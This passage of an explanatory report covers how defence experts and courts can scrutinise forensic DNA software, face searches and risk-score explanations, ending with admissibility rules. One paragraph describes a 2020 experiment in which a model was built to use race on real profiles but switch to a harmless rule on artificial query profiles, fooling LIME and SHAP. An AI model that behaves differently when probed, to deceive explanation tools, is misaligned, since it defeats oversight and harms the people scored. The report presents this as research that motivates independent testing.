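| Laboratory, for the case | 40 | 2 | 24 |
| Perlin and colleagues | 90 | 2 | 3.35 |
| Perlin and colleagues | 20 | 2 | 30.5 million |
| Perlin and colleagues | 10 | 2 | 4.8 million |
| Kalafut and colleagues | 25 | 2 | 125,000 |
| Kalafut and colleagues | 25 | 3 | 20 |
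| Kalafut and colleagues | 10 | 3 | 4 |

Perlin and colleagues conclude that the two programs' results differed because their inputs differed, and that more data gave STRmix more information. The reruns mostly support this, although the ratio was highest at 20 rfu and about six times lower at 10 rfu, where STRmix had 16 more peaks. Kalafut and colleagues also attribute the gap to the different inputs and stress that both programs excluded the man. Thompson named further causes, including differences in modelling and an "ad hoc" TrueAllele procedure at some of the tested DNA sites. Perlin and colleagues reply that the procedure is based on a validation study.

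The threshold probably accounts for most of the gap. But Thompson's broader point still holds, because the same program produced results of 24 and 4.8 million from the same sample.

Most samples are less sensitive than this one. *The impact of parameter variation in the quantification of forensic genetic evidence* compares STRmix ratios at thresholds of 100 and 150 rfu. The ratio changed by less than tenfold in 92% of comparisons for two-person mixtures and 87% for three-person mixtures. In one three-person comparison, however, the ratio was about 15,000 in favour of a person having contributed at one threshold and about 9 million against at the other.

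Thompson recommends that analysts repeat the analysis of low-level samples at several thresholds and report any significant difference. Kalafut and colleagues object that a casework sample can't show which likelihood ratio is better, since a lower threshold lets in both real peaks and artefacts. They want the laboratory to set the threshold beforehand, and they warn that an analyst with a dozen ratios may pick the one they prefer. They are right that reruns cannot identify the best threshold, but a court can still use them to see how much the ratio depends on it. A second expert can avoid selective reporting by disclosing every run.

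The assumed number of contributors can matter just as much. At 40 rfu, only one DNA site in the sample from the bag had more peaks than expected from one person. The analyst assumed two contributors, and Thompson suggested also trying three. Assuming an extra contributor who wasn't there gives the program more ways to explain the peaks under either hypothesis, which generally moves the ratio towards 1. In the 25 rfu runs, changing from two contributors to three cut the ratio from 125,000 to 20.

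An analyst who is unsure whether there were two or three can combine the results. Kalafut and colleagues describe a method by Klaas Slooten and Amke Caliebe that takes a weighted average:

LR = p × LR(2) + (1 − p) × LR(3)

LR(2) and LR(3) are the likelihood ratios for two and three contributors, with the suspect's contribution in the numerator, as is usual. The weight p is the probability that there were two contributors, given the DNA findings and assuming that the suspect was not one of them. For the bag, LR(2) is 0.000008 and LR(3) is 0.05. If p is 99.9%, the weighted average is about 0.00006. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a third contributor would therefore reduce the support for exclusion from 125,000 to about 17,000. STRmix's own function for an uncertain number of contributors also produced about 0.00006.

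For the choice of hypotheses, Butler and colleagues give a textbook example by Jo-Anne Bright and Michael Coble, a two-person mixture tested at only two DNA sites. The data stay the same throughout:

| Assumption or alternative hypothesis | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| The victim is one of the two contributors | 4,143 |
| The alternative is an unrelated person | 2,895 |
| The same, with a 1% correction for shared ancestry | 1,144 |
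| The alternative is the suspect's untested brother | 8 |

The ratio is so low for the brother because brothers share much of their DNA. If the defence case is that a brother handled the object, a ratio calculated against strangers is based on the wrong comparison. The UK's Forensic Science Regulator tells analysts in its guidance to record the reasons for their hypotheses in the case file, so a second expert can see whether anyone considered a relative.

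### Program versions and documented faults

An expert needs to know exactly which version of the software produced the result, because developers correct faults and sometimes introduce new ones. In a 2020 court brief on TrueAllele, the US nonprofit Upturn pointed out that the version used in the case was newer than every validation study the developer had cited.

In December 2014, analysts at Queensland Health, in Australia, discovered the best-known STRmix fault when a single run gave a slightly different likelihood ratio from a database search for the same person. The sample was a three-person mixture in which they had assumed the identity of one contributor. *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (Buckleton, Bright and colleagues, 2022), an account by STRmix's developers, reports that the fault occurred rarely, but more often when an analyst assumed too many contributors. The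 developers acknowledge that they had unintentionally encouraged this by suggesting that too many was safer than too few. They released a corrected version within two weeks.

The press reported the fault in March 2015, and people have disputed its importance ever since. Upturn's brief, relying on a newspaper, described incorrect results in at least 60 Queensland cases. Two accounts from the software's developers are more reassuring. Buckleton and colleagues report a minor change to the ratio in 23 cases and no change in 37. In an earlier reply to Upturn and others, the STRmix team (2021) counted 24 reissued statements, some with the same ratio as before because Australian laboratories cap the figure at 100 billion. The team also reported that every correction reached the court before the hearing, and that a review of more than 20,000 cases in South Australia and New Zealand found only 22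 instances.

A fault in EuroForMix, a free program with public source code, had much larger effects. Some STRmix and EuroForMix developers were comparing their programs on mixtures with known contributors. For one real contributor to a four-person mixture, STRmix produced a ratio of about 6 × 10¹⁹ in favour, while EuroForMix produced about 56 against. The STRmix developers checked the DNA sites one by one and found that EuroForMix had missed a genotype that a person could read from the chart. EuroForMix's author, Øyvind Bleka, then traced the fault to a few lines of code that handled alleles absent from the mixture.

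After Bleka's correction, the developers reran 13 four-person mixtures. The ratio changed more than a thousandfold for 9 of 52 comparisons with true contributors and 718 of 3,198 comparisons with other people.

New York City's medical examiner wrote the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) for its laboratory, which no longer uses it in casework. The program silently left out a DNA site whenever the population frequencies of the alleles found there added up to at least 97% in any of four population groups. Neither the published description nor the validation documents mentioned this rule. Defence analysts discovered it when they reran a validation sample called "pen B" and got a different likelihood ratio from the laboratory's.

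Leaving out a site has the same effect as giving it a ratio of 1. Nathaniel Adams, one of the defence analysts, calculated that the three missing sites should have had ratios of 0.53, 3.13 and 1.33. Their product is about 2.2, so the rule made the evidence in that sample look weaker than it was. Buckleton and colleagues conclude from later comparisons that the rule tended to lower the ratio for true contributors and raise it for other people, an effect they consider small but undesirable. Upturn described the rule as tending to overestimate the likelihood of guilt, which agrees with the direction of the error Buckleton and colleagues report for people who did not contribute.

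### Can testing replace reading the code?

Buckleton and colleagues argue that, in practice, people find faults through testing. They list 18 faults in released DNA programs, and in every case someone first noticed an unexpected result. Outside experts had inspected STRmix's source code three times by 2021 without finding a fault that affected its performance, although the STRmix team now knows that some were present. Other software developers struggled to see a fault in EuroForMix even after Bleka had shown them the lines that contained it.

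Of the 14 faults in STRmix, 11 came to light when someone recalculated intermediate results separately, and in eight of those cases the STRmix team did the recalculation. This is good evidence that reading code alone is a poor way to find faults, but weaker evidence that an expert can do without the code. A defence expert who sees only the final ratio can't recalculate the intermediate results. Buckleton and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not choose their examples at random, and three inspections are too few to show what a longer one might find.

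Tests on known samples are good at finding large errors in situations that someone has thought to test, but they can miss a fault that needs an unusual combination of inputs. Buckleton and colleagues think testing would probably have missed the Queensland fault, and that code review would have missed it too. Tests can also miss a modest shift in the ratio. A ratio of 4 million for a true contributor looks fine even if the published method would have produced 9 million.

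A program can also pass its tests without following its published method. According to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), the court in *State v. Pickett* saw this gap in TrueAllele's validation studies.

Reading the code can reveal undocumented rules and departures from the published formulas. A comment in FST's code described the hidden rule in plain English. Lab Retriever, another DNA program with public code, treated any drop-out probability below 5% as 5%. A careful reader could have spotted this in the code, but apparently nobody did until Buckleton's team and one of the program's developers tried a simple calculation.

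*Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022) argues that the defence needs to run a program as well as read its code, because code review cannot measure how often the program is wrong.

Upturn credits a source code review with exposing FST's rule, while Buckleton and colleagues credit the rerun. The defence used both, learning from the rerun that something was wrong and then finding the cause in the code, which the laboratory released only after a court order. Adams also reviewed STRmix's code in another case, and testified that he had learned important things about how the program worked that he could not have learned elsewhere. The STRmix team accepts that he said this but denies that he testified to anything that harmed the program's performance.

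An expert needs a working copy of the exact software version used in the case, samples with known contributors to test it on, and the source code to consult when a result looks wrong. Testing should usually come first because it shows the expert where in the code to look.

### Repeat runs

Many continuous DNA programs use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that moves at random among possible explanations of the peaks and spends more time on those that fit well. Two runs on the same input can therefore produce different ratios. Rerunning the program with the same version, settings and random seed (the number that starts the random sequence) should reproduce the original result. Running it with new seeds shows how much the result varies by chance.

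Diagnostics can show whether a run was long enough. *Internal Validation of MaSTR™ Probabilistic Genotyping Software* (2022) reports averages over five runs and compares shorter runs with longer ones. The software also plots its estimate of each contributor's share as the run proceeds. If an estimate is still drifting at the end, the run may have been too short.

New York's validation of an early STRmix version found that repeat runs gave ratios within a factor of ten of each other, except for a four-person mixture. A later report from the same laboratory mentions runs that produced a ratio of zero or failed. A reviewer could not see either problem in a case file that contains only the final successful run.

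### Does the validation cover this sample, and what do standards require?

For the bag, an expert would look for tests on two-person mixtures in which one or both people left very little DNA. Ideally, the laboratory will also have stated limits on the samples it can interpret. In *US v. Ortiz* and *US v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded DNA software results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratories had validated.

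ISO 21043, an international standard for all forensic disciplines, covers the process from recovering an item to reporting a conclusion. For DNA software in the United States there is a more specific standard, ASB 018, which the American Academy of Forensic Sciences' standards board published in 2020. It requires a laboratory to:

- test samples that represent its casework in number of contributors, mixture ratio and amount of DNA
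- address accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision
- evaluate the settings that users choose, and consider the effect of assuming too many or too few contributors

The standard does not set a pass mark or a minimum number of samples, or require the laboratory to state the limits it has found. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) checked five STRmix validation reports from four US laboratories against the standard. They concluded that all five could count as compliant, but that none used the observed errors to define which types of sample the laboratory should not interpret.

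Two of the laboratories gave the program the true number of contributors, which an analyst in a real case does not know, so their tests did not include errors in estimating it. In one of New York's reports, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and some of the program's false exclusions resulted from that mistake. In Maryland's 2024 tests, the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate 16%. The laboratory called this performance "as expected" in its report, but it had not said beforehand what rates would be acceptable. Only two of the five reports describe mixtures made specifically to test relatives, the situation in which the textbook ratio fell to 8.

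According to the memo that opens Colorado's report, ESR, the New Zealand institute that developed STRmix, submitted the summary and data files. A second expert should therefore ask whose analysts chose the settings in a validation study, since those analysts may not have had the same training or followed the same procedures as the ones who handle cases.

Jin and colleagues read each requirement as leniently as they could. Three of the reports predate the standard, and only Maryland's report includes a claim of compliance. The study therefore shows what the wording permits, not how accreditation bodies apply it. Two of the five researchers frequently testify as experts on this kind of evidence. Even so, a court can't tell from a statement of compliance with ASB 018 whether the laboratory tested samples like the one in the case.

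### The wording of the report

STRmix can report the lower end of a range around its likelihood ratio. This is cautious when the ratio is above 1, because it understates the evidence against the suspect. But when the ratio is below 1, the lower end is the most extreme figure and may overstate the support for exclusion. The analyst in the bag case reported the lower end. Kalafut and colleagues knew of no guidance on which end to use, and noted that STRmix did not show users the upper end.

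They also give the ratio reported in the case as 0.11, or about 1 in 9, whereas Thompson gives 1 in 24, and they do not explain the difference. A report should label each figure as a best estimate or as one end of a range, and state the hypotheses, threshold and number of contributors beside it. A second expert can then check that the summary matches the figures and does not turn a statement about the evidence into one about who left the DNA.

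Comparing two programs' results cannot show which one to trust. Riman, Iyer and Vallone (2021), in *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems*, found some two-person mixtures for which STRmix's likelihood ratio was more than a thousand times EuroForMix's, and others for which it was the reverse. Kalafut and colleagues reply that the study misused EuroForMix, as its authors partly acknowledged. They compare such studies to hearing two different weather forecasts, which doesn't help much until someone checks how often each forecaster has been right. An expert who reports that two programs disagree should also report how each performed on known samples of the same kind.

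### The same checks for a face search

Suppose police take a still from a shop's security camera, brighten it, rotate the face towards the viewer and search a database. The operator selects the ninth candidate, and an investigator arrests him. A second expert would need at least these records:

- **The original recording**, with its date, source and custody history. It may contain a better frame, or show that compression has distorted the face.
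- **The edited search image and a log of the edits.** The expert can search with both versions. If the suspect appears only after the editing, the operator may have created part of the resemblance.
- **The software version, the threshold and the state of the database on that day.** Police add and delete photographs, so a later search can return different people even if the software has not changed. Records of earlier searches would show whether the operator kept lowering the threshold until a plausible face appeared.
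- **The full candidate list, with scores and ranks.** It shows the eight people whom the software ranked above the suspect and whether anyone considered them.
- **The examiner's notes**, including differences as well as similarities, and what the examiner already knew about the case. If a second examiner checked the match, the notes should record whether that person knew the first one's conclusion.

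The expert would also ask whether anyone had tested the software on images as dark, blurred or steeply angled as this one. The report should describe the result as a possible match to be investigated further.

### What can make re-examination impossible

Sometimes the laboratory has used up the sample. Analysts can copy the whole DNA extract in one reaction or divide it between several, and Butler and colleagues cite research on the advantages of each. With a trace sample, using all of the extract at once may produce a clearer chart, but it leaves nothing for another laboratory to test. An expert can still repeat the interpretation from the raw file, but cannot test whether someone contaminated the extract or switched two tubes. If a test will use up the sample, the laboratory can reduce the damage by telling the defence beforehand and letting its expert observe.

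Some tools run on a company's own servers, so the company can change the model without the police or laboratory installing anything. If a later face search returns a different list, an expert may be unable to tell whether the first search went wrong or the model changed. Recording the version number solves this only if the company keeps the old version working. Many generative assistants also choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different text even when the model has not changed. The agency therefore has to save the request and the draft when the draft is produced.

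Nobody can reliably reconstruct a missing log from the final result. An expert who had the bag's edited data and settings could rerun STRmix and get a ratio close to 24, but still couldn't tell whether the analyst had first assumed three contributors and discarded that result.

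## Does explaining a model's output help someone challenge it?

Few defendants will get the logs, software and expert time needed for a full re-examination, but an explanation is much easier to provide. In the risk-score experiment reported in *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025), participants saw a score of 7 out of 10 with a short explanation: the person had eight previous adult offences and a felony charge, and the lack of juvenile offences had lowered the score slightly. A defendant who reads this knows which facts counted, but not whether 7 is the right score for someone with those facts.

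Researchers have three main ways to make an output understandable. Feature attribution divides the credit for a score among the facts that went into it. A counterfactual describes a small change to those facts that would have changed the result. An interpretable model, like the PSA's points table, is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, so it needs no separate explanation. Attributions and counterfactuals are called post-hoc explanations because a separate method produces them after the model gives its answer.

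### Dividing up a score

The best-known attribution method uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. Suppose a risk tool gives a person a score of 20 with neither of two factors, 30 with only factor A, 40 with only factor B, and 70 with both. To explain a score of 70, the method adds the factors one at a time, in every order, and averages how much each one changes the score.

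| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 30 − 20 = 10 | 70 − 30 = 40 |
| B first, then A | 70 − 40 = 30 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

A gets 20 points and B gets 30, which together with the starting 20 make 70. The general formula for factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of factors, S is a set of factors that does not include i, |S| is the number of factors in S, and v(S) is the score when only those factors are present. The sum runs over every such set. Twenty factors can form more than a million sets, so software such as SHAP often estimates the values from a sample of them.

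These credits don't show how the factors work together. Alone, A adds 10 points and B adds 20. The other 20 points are added only when a person has both factors, and the method splits them equally between A and B. Now suppose the court treats any score above 45 as high risk, and the defendant can prove that factor A is a mistake in his record. He might subtract A's 20 points from 70, get 50, which is still high risk, and decide not to seek a correction. But the tool gives a person with only factor B a score of 40, so the correction would take him out of the high-risk group.

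Most real models cannot produce a score when a fact is missing. To "remove" a person's age, the software has to substitute other ages, drawn either from everyone in the data or only from people who resemble that person in other respects. The two choices can credit the facts differently for the same score.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, generates many made-up profiles similar to the defendant's, runs the model on each, and fits a straight-line formula to the results. The weights in that formula are the explanation. They approximate how the score changes when the facts change slightly, and the approximation may be poor if the model behaves irregularly for profiles close to the defendant's.

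A counterfactual explanation gives the most similar set of facts that would have received a different decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives an example from German credit data. A model rejected an applicant who asked for 1,344 marks but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight for this applicant. Most people would expect a larger loan to be harder to get, so both explanations look like evidence that something is wrong.

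### What a correct explanation leaves open

Suppose factor A in the Shapley example is a missed court date and factor B is a pending charge. The calculation gives A 20 points even if another man with the same name missed the date. But the explanation shows the defendant that the tool used a missed date, so he can check the record. This is probably the most practical benefit of an explanation, though a list of the recorded facts would work just as well.

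The arithmetic also works for any score, even a bad one. If the tool should have given people with both factors a score of 50, Shapley values would still divide up 70 without revealing the error. Finding it would take a validation study.

An explanation of a risk score leaves out any fact the tool never received, such as that the defendant missed court because he was in hospital. *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (2025) points out that many risk tools do not distinguish felony arrests from misdemeanour arrests. A defendant with only minor arrests could therefore get an accurate explanation of his score that omits the fact that helps him most.

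### When explanations disagree

Two experts can also give the court different reasons for the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical review, describes an earlier comparison of six attribution methods on four benchmarks. The median rank correlations between methods were below 0.5, where 1 means that two methods put the factors in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. In case studies that included German credit data, *XALIGN* (2026) found that LIME and two versions of SHAP sometimes disagreed even about whether a fact pushed the prediction up or down.

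Part of this disagreement is harmless. Shapley values divide the gap between a score and a starting point, whereas LIME estimates a slope, so the two methods need not give the same numbers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking first that both methods explain the same output with the same factors, then that they share a starting point and a rule for missing facts, and finally that each used enough samples. A difference is a real disagreement only if it remains after those checks. A court that hears two experts could ask for the same checks.

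Chance can also change an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that random sampling made LIME's results for the same person vary 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. Running LIME again changed its ranking of the factors more than replacing exact ages with age bands did. An expert who relies on LIME should therefore disclose repeat runs, just as a DNA analyst should.

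Explanations can also depend on the choice of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different models that made the same predictions and found that it attributed those predictions to different factors. The paper also cites earlier work in which explanations changed when developers retrained the same type of model from a new random seed. The problem of equally accurate models therefore extends to explanations. Even if all the models an agency could use rate a defendant as high risk, the factors given for that rating may depend on which model it chooses.

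One side in a dispute may also want the explanation to mislead. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Dylan Slack and colleagues used COMPAS data to show that a developer can fool both LIME and SHAP. Both methods query a model with artificial profiles, which often look unlike those of real people. Slack's team built a model that relied on race for real people but switched to a harmless rule when a profile looked artificial, so the explanations could point to the harmless rule. There is no evidence that a vendor has done this in a court tool, but a defence expert still has reason to test the model directly instead of relying on the vendor's explanations.

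### Do explanations improve decisions?

Judges and investigators also read explanations, but experiments give limited support for the idea that a good one helps them notice a wrong output. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered difficult questions in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation did not make them more accurate, although their confidence rose over the course of the experiment. Judging by its test statistics, the study seems to have had only about 27 participants.

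*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reported results separately for right and wrong AI advice, which is the more useful test for human review. When the AI was right, written explanations increased the share of people who followed it from 69.9% to 74.6%. When it was wrong, 40.0% of people overrode it without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Explanations improved overall results by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but they did this by persuading people to accept good advice, whereas a defendant with a wrong score needs a reviewer who rejects bad advice.

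Other experiments suggest that a fluent explanation can make errors harder to catch. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations from a language model made people rely on the AI more, and much of the increase came from cases where it was wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed. The researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that the effect depends on the reader's experience with AI. With text explanations, wrong suggestions misled 73.3% of participants with no AI experience and 36.9% of those with some. Bar charts were the worst format for experienced participants, misleading 59.0% of them when the suggestion was wrong.

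Whether an explanation helps depends on what it contains. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions together with an AI, and explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking study, people who trusted the AI less used the underlying evidence more, and those who trusted it more used its explanations more. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". This is only a correlation, but it fits the other results. Comparing an output with the evidence gives readers a way to discover that it is wrong. If they have only the AI's reasons, they must judge whether those reasons sound plausible.

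*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes an experiment closer to court work. Non-experts decided, with and without an AI's recommendation, whether to grant parole to people whose profiles varied in sex, ethnicity and recidivism. Explanations about fairness made their decisions fairer. That is a benefit, but treating groups more equally is a different skill from noticing that one person's score is wrong.

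### Using a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that courts should stop explaining complex models and use interpretable ones. Her main objection to post-hoc explanations is that they can't be completely faithful to the model. An explanation that matched the model in every case would make the model unnecessary. If the explanation matches in only 90% of cases, a defendant can't know whether his case is among the other 10%.

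Her alternative would be unattractive if simple models made many more mistakes, but for risk scores they apparently don't. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS on the Broward County records that ProPublica had collected. COMPAS was right for about 65% of defendants. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions was right for about 67%. Rudin's group built a set of rules from the same records with roughly the same accuracy as COMPAS:

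- predict rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20
- otherwise, predict it for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- otherwise, predict it for anyone with more than three previous offences
- otherwise, predict no rearrest

A defendant can apply these rules in a few seconds and see which fact he would have to correct. He can also object to their use of sex or the weight they give to youth. The rules are still wrong about a third of the time, so their main advantage over COMPAS is that people can dispute them.

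Brandon Garrett, a law professor, and Rudin developed the legal argument in *The Right to a Glass Box*. They contend that judges have accepted secrecy partly because they assume black-box tools are more accurate. Garrett and Rudin think readable models may often do better in practice, because criminal justice records contain many errors and the people who use a tool need to understand it. They would presume in favour of such models and make the government justify any exception.

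The case for simple models is weaker outside risk assessment. A risk tool starts with a few facts that people can readily interpret, such as age or a previous conviction. A face recognition program starts with pixels, and nobody has written a short list of rules that recognises faces, or speech, as well as a trained neural network does. A rule against complexity would also have preserved the older binary methods for DNA mixtures, which were easier to follow by hand than the probabilistic genotyping that replaced them but made poorer use of the data.

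The philosopher Alex John London has made a similar point about medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to because they had evidence that it was effective. On this view, a court should care more about how a tool performed in tests than about whether anyone can understand how it works. The argument is sound if the tests cover cases like the one before the court. Outsiders cannot yet check this from public data for many DNA mixtures. In those cases, Garrett and Rudin's presumption would at least rightly put the burden on the government, since it can commission the missing tests and the defendant usually cannot.

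However, people don't always examine a model carefully just because they can understand it. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2021 experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues as evidence that greater interpretability can make people overconfident.

### Evidence that would justify overturning a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what a person would have to show to get a decision reversed. They contrast this with recourse, the more common subject of research on counterfactuals. When a bank refuses a loan, an applicant seeking recourse accepts that the refusal was right and wants to know what to change, while an applicant contesting it maintains that the bank was wrong.

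Legal scholars have often suggested that explanations can help people contest a model's output by exposing conflicts with common sense, such as when an applicant would have done better by asking for more money. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even when the common-sense expectation is correct, such a conflict shows only that the model makes an error in the person's case or a similar one, not necessarily in the person's own.

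In a simplified version of their example, an applicant has a 20% chance of repaying a loan, but the model estimates 40%. The bank lends only when the estimate is above 50%, so it rejects him. A very similar applicant has a 26% chance of repaying, but the model estimates 52% and the bank lends to her. The rejected man learns from a counterfactual explanation that a tiny difference would have got him the loan. He is right that the bank should have treated the two applicants alike, but it should have done so by rejecting her too.

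They identify three kinds of evidence that can go further.

**Conflicting models.** Suppose a developer could equally well have used any of 100 models, and 70 of them rate a defendant as high risk while 30 rate him as low. If low is the answer that his recorded facts warrant, 70 of the models are wrong. If high is the answer, 30 are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about him. In general, the minimum chance of error equals the share of models on the smaller side:

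θ = min(share that say high risk, share that say low risk)

The calculation applies only if the rival models come from the same development process and nobody selected them with this defendant in mind. It also doesn't apply if the developer has a good reason to prefer the chosen model.

A defendant can challenge a tool's output by showing that an entry in his record is false and that the tool gives a different result with the true one. To do this, he needs to know what the tool recorded about him and to have it run again with the correction. An agency that trusts its tool would find it hard to defend the old result. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025) explains that European lawyers still dispute whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers input data and the weight of each factor.

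**Missing facts can change the answer.** A student accused of cheating might produce dated drafts that the detection software never saw. Freiesleben and colleagues apply the philosophical principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. They prove that extra information cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision-maker uses it as well as possible. In practice, a model that includes the new fact rarely exists, so the person challenging the decision has to argue for how much the fact matters.

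Lawyers already argue about wrong and missing facts, but conflicting models are a newer kind of evidence. The smaller side in a disagreement can never include more than half the models, so the formula alone cannot show that a decision was more likely wrong than right. It can show that the result was close to a coin toss, which might matter a good deal where the state has to prove its case.

Freiesleben and colleagues also assume that both sides want the correct decision. They acknowledge that many disputes are adversarial, and leave open who should then supply the evidence and who should mediate. Criminal cases are adversarial, and only the developer, who may not want to help the defence, can easily retrain the model many times.

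### A right to test the tool

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes obtaining some of this evidence through what he calls counterfactual interrogation. The affected person chooses what to vary, submits the changes to a test version of the tool and sees the new scores, without access to the source code. The organisation provides an ordinary counterfactual explanation and decides what to vary in it.

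The person would have 30 days to request access and could make 50 queries. The organisation would have to use the version that made the decision, and if it had not kept that version, the presumption would favour the person. In Stewart's example, a hiring program rejects a 58-year-old engineer with a score of 0.42, against a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. That result would give her grounds for appeal, and the employer would have to justify the difference, though it would not prove discrimination or reverse the decision.

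Stewart supports the proposal with a survey of 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025. In the cases that had ended, people with at least partial access to evidence about the tool succeeded in 101 of 109, while those with no access succeeded in one of 11. Once people had access, the quality of the explanation made almost no difference. He warns that the pattern almost certainly reflects which cases lawyers choose to bring, so it does not show that access causes success.

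The survey has more serious problems. One researcher did all the coding. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims and no access if their claims stayed general, which comes close to sorting the cases by strength. The number of completed cases without access is 11 in one table, 13 in another and 14 in his own case list. Three cases that the text describes as having access are listed as having none.

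Some descriptions of the rulings are also wrong. Stewart writes that the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *Loomis* called the opacity of COMPAS "a significant problem". The phrase comes from Justice Shirley Abrahamson's concurrence, where it refers to the court's own lack of understanding of the tool. The majority said Loomis could check the questions and answers in his report, although he could not see how COMPAS weighted them. The survey lists *People v. Wakefield* as a 2024 decision that required disclosure of FST's source code, but New York's highest court decided the case in 2022, it concerned TrueAllele, and the defendant lost. The success rates are therefore not a sound basis for policy, and the proposal has to be judged on its reasoning.

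That reasoning is fairly strong for risk scores. In the Shapley example, one query with factor A removed would show the defendant that his score falls to 40, which the attribution did not show. People with a PSA score can already run such tests by hand, and the vendor of a commercial tool could allow them without revealing its code. But the queries cannot show whether the tool's scores are accurate, and many people would need help choosing useful queries. Stewart suggests publicly funded testing services for them.

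Stewart would not give suspects direct access to criminal investigation tools, since some might learn how to avoid detection. Licensed representatives or inspectors would run the tests instead. An organisation could cheat by making its test version behave better than the one in daily use, so he proposes unannounced tests by regulators and mandatory logs that show any difference between the two versions.

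## When do courts admit machine-generated evidence?

If a defence expert finds a flaw in a tool, the defence can explain it to the jury, which may then give the tool's output less weight. The defence can also ask the judge to exclude the output. That request concerns admissibility, which is whether the judge or jury deciding the facts may consider the evidence. In the United States, what the other side must then prove depends heavily on who presents the output.

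These rules mostly apply at trial. The Federal Rules of Evidence, apart from those on privilege, do not bind judges who are deciding on bail, sentences or warrants. A federal judge can therefore consider a defendant's risk score, or issue a warrant based partly on a face match, without applying any of the tests described here.

### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a man accused of murder wanted an expert to testify about the result of an early lie detector, which measured blood pressure. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the trial judge's refusal to allow the testimony because the technique had not yet gained general acceptance in its field. Several states, including New York, still use this general acceptance standard. It lets a judge rely on specialists' views instead of evaluating the method directly, but a new tool may have few independent specialists,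 and the parties may disagree about which field is relevant. For a DNA program, the field could be genetics, statistics or software engineering.

The US Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in the federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Under *Daubert*, the judge must decide whether the expert's method is reliable. The court suggested five factors to consider: whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has gone through peer review and publication, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it, which had been the test under *Frye*.

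Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the test. The party calling an expert must show that, more likely than not:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact
- the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data
- the testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case

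A 2023 amendment added the words "more likely than not". Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts the evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that many courts had been treating these requirements as matters for the jury to weigh.

For the DNA on the knife handle, the second requirement concerns the instrument's data, the third concerns the software's performance on known samples, and the fourth concerns what the analyst did in this case. Tests on simpler mixtures could therefore satisfy the third requirement but not the fourth.

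### Experts who rely on a tool

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' May agenda book (2026) describes several recent rulings on experts' use of software. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive* (2025), a patent case in the federal court in Delaware, the judge excluded the testimony of the defendant's damages expert, who had used two commercial programs to value patents. The expert could not explain how the first, Derwent, calculated its scores for a patent's impact. He understood how the second, IPLytics, worked, but that was not enough, because he had given its input factors equal values without connecting them to what a patent is worth. One factor was the number of inventors named on the patent, which the judge considered a dubious guide to value.

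In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York court that handles estates and trusts rejected an expert's damages figures as untrustworthy. The expert had checked his calculation with the generative assistant Microsoft Copilot, but he could not remember what he had typed, identify the sources Copilot had used or explain how it worked. The judge entered one request several times and got different figures. When the judge asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, its answer included advice to have experts verify them. The judge found no evidence that the program was reliable, either in general or for this purpose. Because New York uses the *Frye* standard, the judge also called for a hearing on general acceptance before a court admits AI-generated evidence.

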